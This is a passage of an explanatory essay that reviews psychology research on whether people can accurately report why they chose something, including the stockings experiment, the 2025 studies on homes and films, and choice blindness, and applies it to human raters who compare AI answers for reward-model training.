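The observers in the sixth study were strangers who had heard one story. The positive instructions gave them no new facts about the actor, but the observers still offered many more reasons. This shows that a person may need to know very little to offer a reason. If a developer asked an observer to be charitable to raters, the observer's guesses might sound more like the raters' own comments without being more accurate.

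Malle and colleagues counted kinds of explanation, so their results don't show how often observers named the same reason as the actor, or whether either was right. For example, suppose the numbered steps swayed Dana without her noticing. She would be wrong about why she chose A, even though she would be giving a reason, as actors more often do. An observer who said that the layout had made A feel clearer would be correct, and would be giving a causal history, which is more common among observers.

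A person's true reason for one choice may also fail to predict her other choices. Knobe and Malle describe someone searching a cupboard because she wants to find the oregano. When she doesn't need oregano, she often searches the same cupboard for another herb. Her wish for oregano may therefore explain none of the variation in how often she searches there, but it was still her reason this time. Similarly, Dana could have chosen one answer for its warning even though warnings don't predict her votes in general, and her record of 100 votes can't rule this out.

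These studies do not settle whether actors have privileged access to their reasons. Malle and colleagues suggest that actors may give more reasons either because they remember what they considered or because they want to look good. The sixth study offers little support for the second explanation, although actors may already have been giving about as many beliefs as they naturally could. Actors might also sincerely construct a reason that fits the act, as the friendly observers did, and a count of reasons would not distinguish constructed reasons from remembered ones.

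## Observers who guess as well as choosers report: the 1977 experiments

A reason that a chooser remembers can look the same in writing as one made up afterwards. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed a way to tell them apart. A researcher describes the situation to observers and asks what would influence the choice. The observers have no memory of choosing, so they have to rely on general ideas about what people like. If choosers give the same reasons and are no more accurate, they may be relying on those ideas too.

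In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They argued that a person who correctly explains a choice has applied a theory that happens to fit the case.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

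They don't report how often people gave each reason, but they list knit, sheerness and weave as examples of plausible reasons for liking stockings. None of these could have made one pair better than another.

Position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that people may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the previous one. With four identical pairs, this rule leads to the one on the far right. But people didn't mention such a rule either.

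A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks raises a more serious objection, which is that there was no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, so any reason people gave was bound to be wrong. The philosopher compares this to testing colour vision in low light. The experiment shows that people will give reasons for a choice when there are none to find, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong when good reasons exist. Dana could have had a real reason for her vote, because her two answers about wine stains did differ.

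### Reasons that anyone could have given

Unlike the stockings experiment, some of Nisbett and Wilson's other studies had observers. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

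When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the word pairs had probably affected them. But the pairs they thought had influenced them were not the ones with the largest effects. Observers who had only read about the study picked similar pairs, and both groups' judgments were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made almost no difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read a version without it predicted much the same effect.

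Nisbett and Wilson explain such results by people's shared theories about what causes what. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light is changing. Others are assumptions that people pick up from their culture or form from experience. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was at this one. An observer could have reached the same answer without the check.

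Dana's comment about the dryer could have come about this way, since most people would accept a safety warning as a reason to prefer an answer.

### The job applicant's file

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the most direct test of this theory, in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe in detail. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. It included a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. Nisbett and Bellows varied five things:

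- whether the file described her as physically attractive or left out her looks
- whether it described her academic record as superb or left it out
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant

They varied the five factors independently, so any combination could appear. The readers then judged how much they liked the applicant, how intelligent she was, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems and how flexible she would be in dealing with them. Finally, they rated how much each factor had raised or lowered each judgment. These readers are the choosers here, although they judged one person rather than choosing between two.

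The observers used the same kind of seven-point scale but never saw a file. They answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite physically attractive.

The researchers measured each factor's effect by subtracting the average judgment of readers whose files lacked it from the average judgment of readers whose files included it. For example, if readers who learned about the coffee gave the applicant an average of 5.2 for liking and the others gave her 4.8, the spill raised liking by 0.4 points. This gave five measured effects for each judgment to compare with the choosers' five average reports and the observers' five average predictions. The table shows the correlations between these sets of figures, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

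| Judgment | Choosers' reports and observers' predictions | Choosers' reports and measured effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the measured effects on judgments of intelligence. For the other three judgments, Nisbett and Wilson say only that the observers' accuracy was very similar to the choosers'. So the two groups agreed closely on all four judgments but were accurate only on intelligence.

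These correlations are less precise than they look because each is based on only five factors. If we treat the five as a random sample of the factors that might affect such judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. The results are more convincing together because choosers and observers agreed closely all four times.

### Why people were right about intelligence

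Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that intelligence would be the exception. People learn from their culture which facts count as signs of intelligence, and a superb academic record is an obvious one. Liking someone has no such clear rules. Nisbett and Bellows had also chosen some factors for their surprising effects. Earlier research had found, for example, that people rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet them, which few would think of as a reason for liking a stranger.

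Nisbett and Wilson therefore did not consider the choosers' accuracy about intelligence evidence that they had introspected. They proposed a stricter test of awareness, which requires choosers' reports to be more accurate than those of observers who have only a general description of the situation.

Nisbett and Wilson apply the same argument to stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who had shown some ability to say how much weight they gave to different facts. Their training had taught them how much weight to give each fact, so they might have been able to state their weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking for the weights beforehand and counting only the extra accuracy of reports made afterwards.

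Raters are in a similar position if they have studied guidelines that tell them to favour safe and accurate answers. A developer could ask them how much each feature ought to matter before they see any answers, then check whether their later comments predict their votes any better than these initial judgements do.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that choosers may sometimes do better than observers because they know private facts. A woman may know that she always dislikes strangers who slap her on the back, or that she wasn't paying attention to something in the room. Choosers may also do better if observers come from a group with different theories about why people react as they do. A 40-year-old who expects loud music to spoil a party might wrongly explain why an 18-year-old enjoyed the party, although Nisbett and Wilson think the 40-year-old would do well if asked about 18-year-olds in particular.

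### What predicts a good mood

People might know what affects their moods better than what affects their judgment of a file, because they have years of experience of their moods but see only one version of the file. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a master's thesis that reviews this research, describes a test of this by Weiss and Brown. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week, and then said how much each had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the weights that a statistical model gave the same factors, and were almost identical to observers' answers.

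MacCoun points out a flaw in this study. The women had to say what caused their moods, but the records showed only which factors were correlated with those moods.

Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, avoided this problem by asking what predicted people's moods, and they analysed each person separately. Even so, their results supported the shared-theory account, since people's knowledge of their own lives gave them no clear advantage over strangers.

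This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn what affects them simply by living with it, but weaker evidence about explanations of single choices. As MacCoun notes, people had to look back over a long period and may never have stored the relevant details. Dana, by contrast, writes her comment a few seconds after her vote.

### Averages can hide what individuals know

In a 1978 critique of Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller objected, among other things, that the theory seemed impossible to disprove. Choosers' wrong reports could be taken as evidence that they have no access to their mental processes, while their correct reports could be dismissed as good guesses. The stricter test partly answers this objection, because the theory would be weakened if choosers reliably did better than well-informed observers.

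Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more, because she seems human, and the other half one point less, because she seems clumsy. The average effect is zero, and so is the average report if every reader describes her own reaction correctly. An observer who predicts no effect matches both averages but is wrong about every reader.

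Smith and Miller therefore reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, comparing each reader's judgments with her own reports. They found small but significant correlations. Readers who said a factor had influenced them tended to have given higher ratings when it was present.

This suggests that individuals knew something that the averages hid, but a reader who had rated the applicant highly could instead have inferred from her own rating that the academic record must have impressed her. Averaging also cannot explain why the choosers' reports about liking were so inaccurate. If every reader had reported her own reaction correctly, the average report would have been correct too.

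Critics also objected that each person saw only one version of the file. A reader who knows about the coffee can't compare her rating with the one she would have given without knowing, and even the researchers needed both groups to measure the effect. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people who see many versions can work out the influences from their own ratings. They added that "life itself has a between design", meaning that ordinary experience is like the original experiment because we rarely meet two people who differ in only one way.

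Later studies that analysed individuals found more evidence that choosers can report what influenced them. In 1980 Peter White found that people described some influences on their judgments more accurately immediately afterwards than a week later, but that the difference disappeared when he averaged across people as Nisbett and Bellows had. In 1981 Peter Wright and Peter Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges. People described the influences on their own rankings more accurately than their relatives did.

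Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis (1982) measured how much choosers' reports added to what observers expected. Their participants knew in advance that they would have to say what had influenced them. These reports correlated 0.42 with the measured influences, but only 0.15 after the researchers controlled for observers' expectations. In this study, people knew something about their own judgments that observers did not, but most of their accuracy came from ideas that observers shared.

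### Observers who see every rating

MacCoun's own experiment gave observers much more information. He had students read 32 short descriptions of imaginary people and rate on a nine-point scale how much they would like each one. Each description gave the person's gender and described them as highly or averagely intelligent, attractive or unattractive, extraverted or introverted, and liberal or conservative. Together, the descriptions covered every combination.

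Some students rated how much each trait had influenced them immediately after the task, and others did so about a week later. MacCoun also paired some students in the first group with an observer each. These yoked observers read the same descriptions in the same order, listened to a recording of the student doing the task and saw every rating. They then said how much each trait had influenced that student.

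To score accuracy, MacCoun calculated how strongly each trait related to a student's 32 ratings. He then correlated these five figures with the five influence ratings given by the student or observer. This score measures whether people knew which traits mattered most to that student, but not whether they knew if each trait raised or lowered the ratings.

The average score was 0.37 for students reporting immediately, 0.33 for those reporting a week later and 0.34 for observers. The differences were not significant. Among students told to pay careful attention to how they made their judgments, those who reported immediately scored 0.47, but the observers paired with students in this group scored 0.48.

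All of these people did better than chance. The results show no sign that choosers had an advantage, but individual scores varied so much that students reporting immediately could still have had a true advantage of about 0.2.

The traits also made the task easy for someone using a shared theory. For instance, attractive people received higher average ratings than unattractive people (6.09 versus 4.93), as anyone would expect. MacCoun recommends that future studies use influences people would not expect, so that a good general theory cannot substitute for self-knowledge.

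### Reaching the same answer in different ways

Choosers and observers may reach the same answer in different ways. Dana could remember noticing the warning and deciding it mattered, while a colleague could guess that most people would value it. For this reason, Adair and Spinner (1981) object in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* to treating the similarity between choosers' and observers' answers as evidence that choosers have no access to their own minds.

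MacCoun suggests another possibility: observers look inward too. They might imagine making the judgment, notice how they react and report that. Nisbett and Bellows almost invited this in their experiment by asking observers how much they themselves would like the person.

Nisbett and Bellows's choosers and observers made similar mistakes about liking, sympathy and flexibility. These mistakes are better evidence that the two groups shared theories than their agreement about intelligence is. A teacher would likewise suspect a common source if two students gave the same unusual wrong answers in an exam, whereas matching correct answers might only mean that both knew the subject.

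But the choosers might have drawn on the theory before they gave their reports. A chooser could have believed that an applicant's looks matter, consciously thought about them while reading the file and later remembered doing so. Her memory would be correct even if the thought had made no difference to her rating. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stockings experiment, makes the related argument that sceptics have tested whether people know the causes of their decision-making, when introspection is about the decision-making itself.

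This distinction may not reassure a developer much. To train a reward model, the developer needs to know what changed Dana's vote, and an accurate record of her thoughts may not include it.

### When there is something to remember

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explain when people's reports of their thinking should be reliable. In their model, people can report information they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. They can do this by thinking aloud during a task, or by answering a question shortly afterwards if it helps them recall the specific occasion. If they never attended to the information, they have to infer an answer.

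Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review encouraged inference. In one, the experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. People could easily answer from general knowledge, without trying to remember what they had thought. Ericsson and Simon also argue that in most of the studies, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory.

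The delay can't explain the stockings result, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen. But the model predicts the result if people never attended to position. The two theories agree on this point, but disagree about whether people can report the considerations they did attend to.

Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that people can sometimes report the reasons for their choices accurately. In an experiment by Schwartz, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement. The reason was consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that they expect people to be accurate on tasks like sorting cards by a rule. Choosing between two answers about a stain may involve both explicit rules and reactions that a rater never puts into words.

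The content of a report can also help to show where it came from. In Ericsson and Simon's example, someone who has just solved a problem and says only that she used subgoals may be guessing, but she is more likely to be remembering if she at once describes a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence of how she solved it. Similarly, anyone reading the two answers could write "it had a warning". If Dana wrote that she had been leaning towards B until she reached the last line of A, an observer could hardly have guessed that, and a recording of what she read and when could help to check it.

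Researchers lost confidence that comparing choosers with observers could settle the matter. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote White's 1987 verdict that the original proposal was "at present untestable", partly because an accurate report need not come from introspection. They turned to choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make. Experiments published in 2025 compared choosers with observers again, and this time the choosers knew more.

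## Choosers who know more than observers: the 2025 experiments on homes and films

MacCoun found that observers who had seen all 32 of a student's ratings could describe what influenced those ratings about as well as the student could. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 100 choices per person and more than 1,100 people in all, and found that the choosers did better than the observers.

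### A hundred choices, then a report

In two of the studies, people chose between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they chose between real films on attributes such as plot and dialogue, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. People saw each pair in a table listing both options' attributes, and they had to wait seven seconds before answering. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to describe it later.

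After the last choice, people reported their weights, meaning how much they had cared about each attribute. They did this in three formats: rating every attribute on a 100-point scale, ticking the ones they had cared about, and picking the one they had used most. They also said whether they preferred more or less of each attribute. Then they read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each one matched the way they had chosen. (Some people answered the questions about shortcuts first.)

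### Working out the weights from the choices

To check these reports, the researchers estimated each person's weights from the choices alone. The simplest model is a weighted sum:

value of a home = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉.

Each a is the home's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight the chooser gives that attribute, from −1 to 1, with a negative weight for something unwanted, such as traffic. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the more one home's value exceeds the other's, the more likely the chooser is to pick it. An extra number in the formula accounts for differences in how consistently people choose.

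Suppose Ravi, an invented renter, considers only three attributes and gives size a weight of 0.7, kitchen quality 0.2 and quiet 0.4. Home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.3 for quiet. Home B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The values are

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.79

B: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.74

so Ravi leans slightly towards A. But people often avoid this much arithmetic, and the three shortcuts simplify it in different ways.

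| How Ravi chooses | Value of A | Value of B | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.79 | 0.74 | A |
| Single attribute: only size counts | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Equal weights: all three attributes count the same | 1.4 | 2.0 | B |
| Better or worse: on each attribute, the better home scores 1 and the other 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |

A chooser can combine the better-or-worse shortcut with either of the others, which makes six possible methods including the weighted sum. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, estimated how likely the person was to have used each one, and averaged the resulting weights, counting the likelier methods more. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly. The fitted weights would be less reliable for real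 people who choose in some other way or change their minds partway through, as some might.

### How accurate the choosers were

If Ravi reports weights of 0.8 for size, 0.5 for the kitchen and 0.4 for quiet, he is right that size mattered most, but he exaggerates the kitchen. His reports correlate at 0.80 with the fitted weights and are off by 0.13 on average. Both figures match the participants' averages in the first study of homes. The average correlation was 0.86 in the second study of homes, which gave each person a different set of pairs, and 0.57 for films.

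About half the people choosing homes seemed to use a single attribute, and they could score a perfect 1.0 by naming it. Without them, the average correlations for homes fell only to 0.75 and 0.82. For films, where just 15% of people used a single attribute, the average fell to 0.52. Morris and colleagues also checked whether knowing which attributes they had ignored raised people's scores. When they counted only the three attributes with the highest weights, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

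The scoring was generous in one respect, because the researchers combined the three answer formats according to the decision method each person's choices suggested. If Ravi's choices pointed to a single attribute, his score depended mostly on whether he had picked that attribute from the list, even if he had also rated several others highly. But other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results, and observers later answered in the same formats, so the scoring is unlikely to explain why choosers did better.

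People were less accurate about their methods. In the studies of homes, 35% and 36% of people correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts. In the film study, 47% did. About 17% would have been correct by guessing.

Some people reported their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. The researchers measured reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. A developer therefore probably could not identify the most self-aware raters by asking them to judge their own insight.

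### Watching someone else choose

The researchers then matched each of 421 new participants at random with someone from the first study of homes or the film study. These observers saw every pair that their chooser had seen. After seven seconds they learned which option the chooser had picked, and they had to click on it before moving on. At the end they answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and methods. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus that rose with their accuracy, so the incentives favoured the observers.

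Observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, on average 0.17 and 0.25 lower than choosers' reports. Choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. The ratios were the same for reports of individual shortcuts, and choosers were 24% to 35% more likely to get the whole method right. In the film study, choosers had only a weak advantage on one measure of accuracy about methods.

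The gap may have been smaller for homes because an observer can easily notice that someone always chooses the biggest one. Observers had more to work out with films, since most people combined several attributes.

These choosers passed Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test of awareness. MacCoun's result does not necessarily conflict with this, because his experiment could have missed an advantage of roughly this size. He also scored responses differently, so the two sets of correlations are only roughly comparable.

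### Is this privileged access?

Morris and colleagues conclude that choosers have some first-person knowledge that observers lack, plausibly through introspection. They also consider other ways choosers could have gained an advantage.

Choosers might have worked out what they cared about from their past choices. Observers had seen the same choices and could do this too, but their best efforts fell short. That counts against this explanation only if both groups remembered the choices equally well. Someone who has just weighed a bigger home against a quieter one may remember the trade-off better than someone who was told the answer and then clicked on it. The seven-second wait and the bonus were meant to keep observers attentive, but they can't guarantee equally good memories.

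The researchers calculated the fitted weights from the choices alone, so an observer who could do the same calculation would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that choosers know more than human observers can infer by watching them. A computer with enough of a rater's votes might do better than either group.

Choosers might also have had private theories about themselves. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Manhattan resident who assumes they care more about location and less about size than most people do. Such a person could report the right weights without noticing anything about how they had chosen. If theories like this explained the gap, observers who resembled their chooser in age, gender and other demographic traits should have been more accurate, since they would be more likely to hold similar theories. But demographic similarity explained only about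 1% of the variation in observers' accuracy, and the data were more than five times as likely if it made no difference than if it did.

That rules out theories people share with others like them, but not the private facts that Nisbett and Wilson allowed for, such as a woman knowing that she can't stand traffic. Morris and colleagues reply that people with more experience of choosing homes or films should then have been more accurate, and they weren't. They add that few people have chosen a home from a table of nine scores, so old memories may not have helped much. These points are reasonable, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't settle the question.

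They propose a better test that uses subtle visual cues, which can change how people choose between options like these in ways that people would find hard to predict. If choosers could accurately report the change, neither their past nor their theories about themselves would be likely to explain their accuracy.

First-person knowledge can also be an ordinary memory of a decision. Ravi might decide after a few pairs to take the bigger home every time, and later remember deciding that. An observer could only infer his rule, but Nisbett and Wilson never said that people couldn't remember rules they had set for themselves. The instruction to pay attention to how they were choosing may have encouraged people to adopt such rules. People who combined several attributes were also fairly accurate, and remembering a rule explains their accuracy less easily.

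### Why experts expected less

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The average prediction for the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.44, about half the actual figures of 0.80 and 0.86. Only three experts predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the experts predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

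Expectations may have been low partly because earlier researchers assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. In these studies only 40% of people did. Suppose Ravi gives equal weight to size and quiet, ignores the kitchen and accurately says so. A researcher who insists on graded weights might estimate 0.9 for size, 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen, because a limited number of choices can't determine the weights exactly. Ravi's report would then correlate with the estimate at only 0.87, even though the report was accurate.

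This criticism is fair, but it may not explain much of the difference. Earlier studies also relied on small groups of students and offered no incentives. The criticism barely applies to Nisbett and Bellows's experiment on the job applicant, which compared average ratings and didn't depend on any assumption about how each reader combined the facts.

### Other tests of people's weights

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, asked people to make 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes, and then to divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each had mattered. The correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs.

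These figures measure something different from Morris and colleagues' figures for homes, which look much better. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person. If nearly everyone cares about price, a person gets credit for saying so, and so would an observer who guessed it. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and checked whether people who said they cared about it more than others really did. Someone who described the average person's tastes would get no credit on this measure.

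Fourteen choices are also too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, and even their correlations only reached 0.59 to 0.65. Real people's correlations were not much lower. Their self-knowledge was still clearly imperfect on another measure, since their stated and fitted weights implied different choices 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated choosers.

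One group returned a day or two later and made 14 new choices between homes. The weights fitted to their first set of choices predicted 84% of the new ones, and the weights they had stated on the first day predicted 82%. Guessing would have predicted 33%. When a developer has only a few votes from a rater, asking the rater for their weights may be nearly as good as fitting a model.

Cash and Oppenheimer were more pessimistic in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), warning that parents choosing a school were likely to look for the wrong information. Parents with children of high-school age knew no more about their own weights than other participants did, which fits Morris and colleagues' finding that experience did not help.

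The worst result comes from an undergraduate thesis, Farber's *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), in which 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% gave first place to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, close to the 11% expected by chance. But Morris and colleagues had shown in simulations that they needed about 100 choices per person to estimate nine weights. With 27, the attribute that appears to matter most may often be the wrong one, and a person who ranked the attributes correctly would then be counted as mistaken. Over half of Farber's participants also showed no systematic method.

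People may spread their answers too evenly when asked how much each thing matters. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, doctors rated seven considerations almost equally, at 13% to 16% of the total importance each. But when they chose between hypothetical cases, the safety of the fetus accounted for 71%. The doctors were rating importance in general and the figures are group averages, so the study doesn't test whether they knew how they had chosen. Still, a reward model trained to match the ratings would badly underrate safety.

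Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, found a similar pattern in individuals' political choices. They asked Americans to choose between immigrants, Senate candidates and climate policies, each described by six attributes. For several attributes, the fitted weights split people into one group that seemed to ignore the attribute and another that gave it a very high weight. People's own ratings didn't show this sharp division. Perhaps people say they care a little about attributes that never affect their choices.

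Banavar and Bansak also explain why we can't always infer a person's method from their choices. If Ravi gives size a weight of 0.9 and everything else very little, he may read the whole table and still choose the bigger home every time. He would make the same choices if he read only the line for size. This matters for Morris and colleagues' studies of homes because the two homes in each pair always differed substantially on every attribute, so one attribute could always decide the choice. When Banavar and Bansak let some attributes be equal, the share of people who seemed to rely only on the attribute that mattered most to them, among those that differed, fell from 54% to 45%. These people also tended to answer faster, which suggests that many of them were reading less.

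### Language models that report their weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave language models the same kind of test. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights for five features of the options, which the training examples never stated. The models then reported the weights in separate conversations, without seeing their choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like could not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

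Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, training might have stored a fact about each character's preferences alongside the habit of choosing that way, and the model could retrieve that fact without monitoring its decision. The stored fact would be much like the Manhattan resident's theory about themselves, and the experiment can't rule out this possibility either. The experiment also had no observer model that studied the same choices and tried to work out the weights.

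In *Worth the Weight*, which used Cash and Oppenheimer's method, GPT-4o reported the weights it gave to features of homes when choosing among them less accurately than 436 people reported theirs. Three newer models (ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did as well as people or better. These models were using preferences they already had, so they might have scored well just by describing what most people want in a home.

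### From a table of homes to two answers

A rater comparing AI outputs doesn't get a table of attributes, so Dana had to notice the numbered steps and the warning herself. She may not have thought of layout as something to care about. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to report when nobody spells them out.

The list also helped people explain their choices. If someone asked Dana how much numbered steps had mattered across her 100 votes, she might realise that she usually picked the answer that had them, even though she had never mentioned steps in a comment. Morris and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how they had chosen before showing them the detailed questions, but did not analyse these descriptions in the paper. Their results are therefore about how well people can rate influences that a researcher has already named, whereas people filling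 in a comment box have to identify the influences themselves.

An annotator also uses a comment box to explain one vote, whereas the choosers reported their weights across 100 choices. Ravi may know that he generally cares most about size and still be wrong about why he chose a particular home, especially if the two homes were about the same size.

A developer could adapt the design by giving raters a list of features after each batch of votes and asking how much each had influenced them. Observers could answer the same questions after reading the votes, and the developer could compare both sets of answers with a model fitted to the votes to see which was more accurate. The list would have to include features that raters might not want to admit mattered. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that involve social biases. Similarly, a rater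 who favours confident-sounding answers over correct ones might be reluctant to admit it.

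## Raters who explain a choice they did not make

Nobody can tell whether Dana's comment about the dryer comes from memory or from a second look at answer A, because the answer she chose is also the one in front of her. Choice blindness experiments separate the two possibilities by secretly replacing the chosen option with the rejected one before asking for a reason.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the method with 120 people and 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each person pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then slid the photograph across the table, and the person picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the person the face they had not chosen.

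People objected at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Including swaps that people identified when they learned about the trick raised the figure to no more than 26%. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

A person who explains a swapped choice is unknowingly explaining it as an observer would. They have no memory of preferring the new face, so a reason that fits only that face must come from looking at it now. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) gives the example of someone who said "I liked the earrings" when the woman they had chosen wore none. Other people gave reasons that could only be about their original choice, such as a smile when the new face was solemn. Many reasons, such as having a nice face, could apply to either.

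People's explanations of swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people normally make up their reasons. But true and invented reasons can sound equally confident, so the similarity is weak evidence that both have the same source.

### The same trick with AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to preference annotation. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one the rater had rejected. No page labeled the answer A or B or showed the other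 answer.

Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu then used language models to compare each comment with both answers and identify which one it described. The last column of the table shows what Dana might write if she chose A, with its steps and warning, and then saw B.

| The rater's comment | Number | Share | Dana's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This isn't the one I picked" |
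| Matches the original answer | 69 | 34.5% | "It warned me about the dryer" |
| Matches the shown answer | 42 | 21% | "It went into more detail" |
| Matches neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "It was helpful" |

In one of Wu's examples, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The rater chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited its remark about brightness, which was not in the answer the rater had chosen.

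### What the matching comments imply

Of the 111 comments that matched one answer or the other, 69 (62%) matched the answer the rater had actually chosen. An observer who saw only the displayed answer could not have written these 69 comments, so the raters who wrote them were not simply describing what was on the screen.

But a comment can match the original answer without giving the true reason for the vote. If Dana saw B and still mentioned the dryer, that would show only that she remembered the warning in A, not that it had swayed her. The retyped pairs suggest that the numbered steps swayed her instead. An observer who had read both answers and knew her vote could also have mentioned the dryer.

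Wu suggests that these raters may have detected the swap implicitly. Some may have noticed it and explained their real choice anyway. Others may have missed it because they assumed that the page showed their choice and wrote from memory without reading it.

Each of the 42 comments that matched the shown answer cited a feature that only the rejected answer had, which cannot be why the rater preferred the other one. At least a fifth of the comments on swapped trials therefore gave a reason that did not cause the vote. We can't assume the same rate for ordinary votes, because the answer shown there is the one the rater chose. Even a rater who looks for a reason only after voting will name a feature of that answer, and the feature may have influenced the vote.

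### How far to trust the figures

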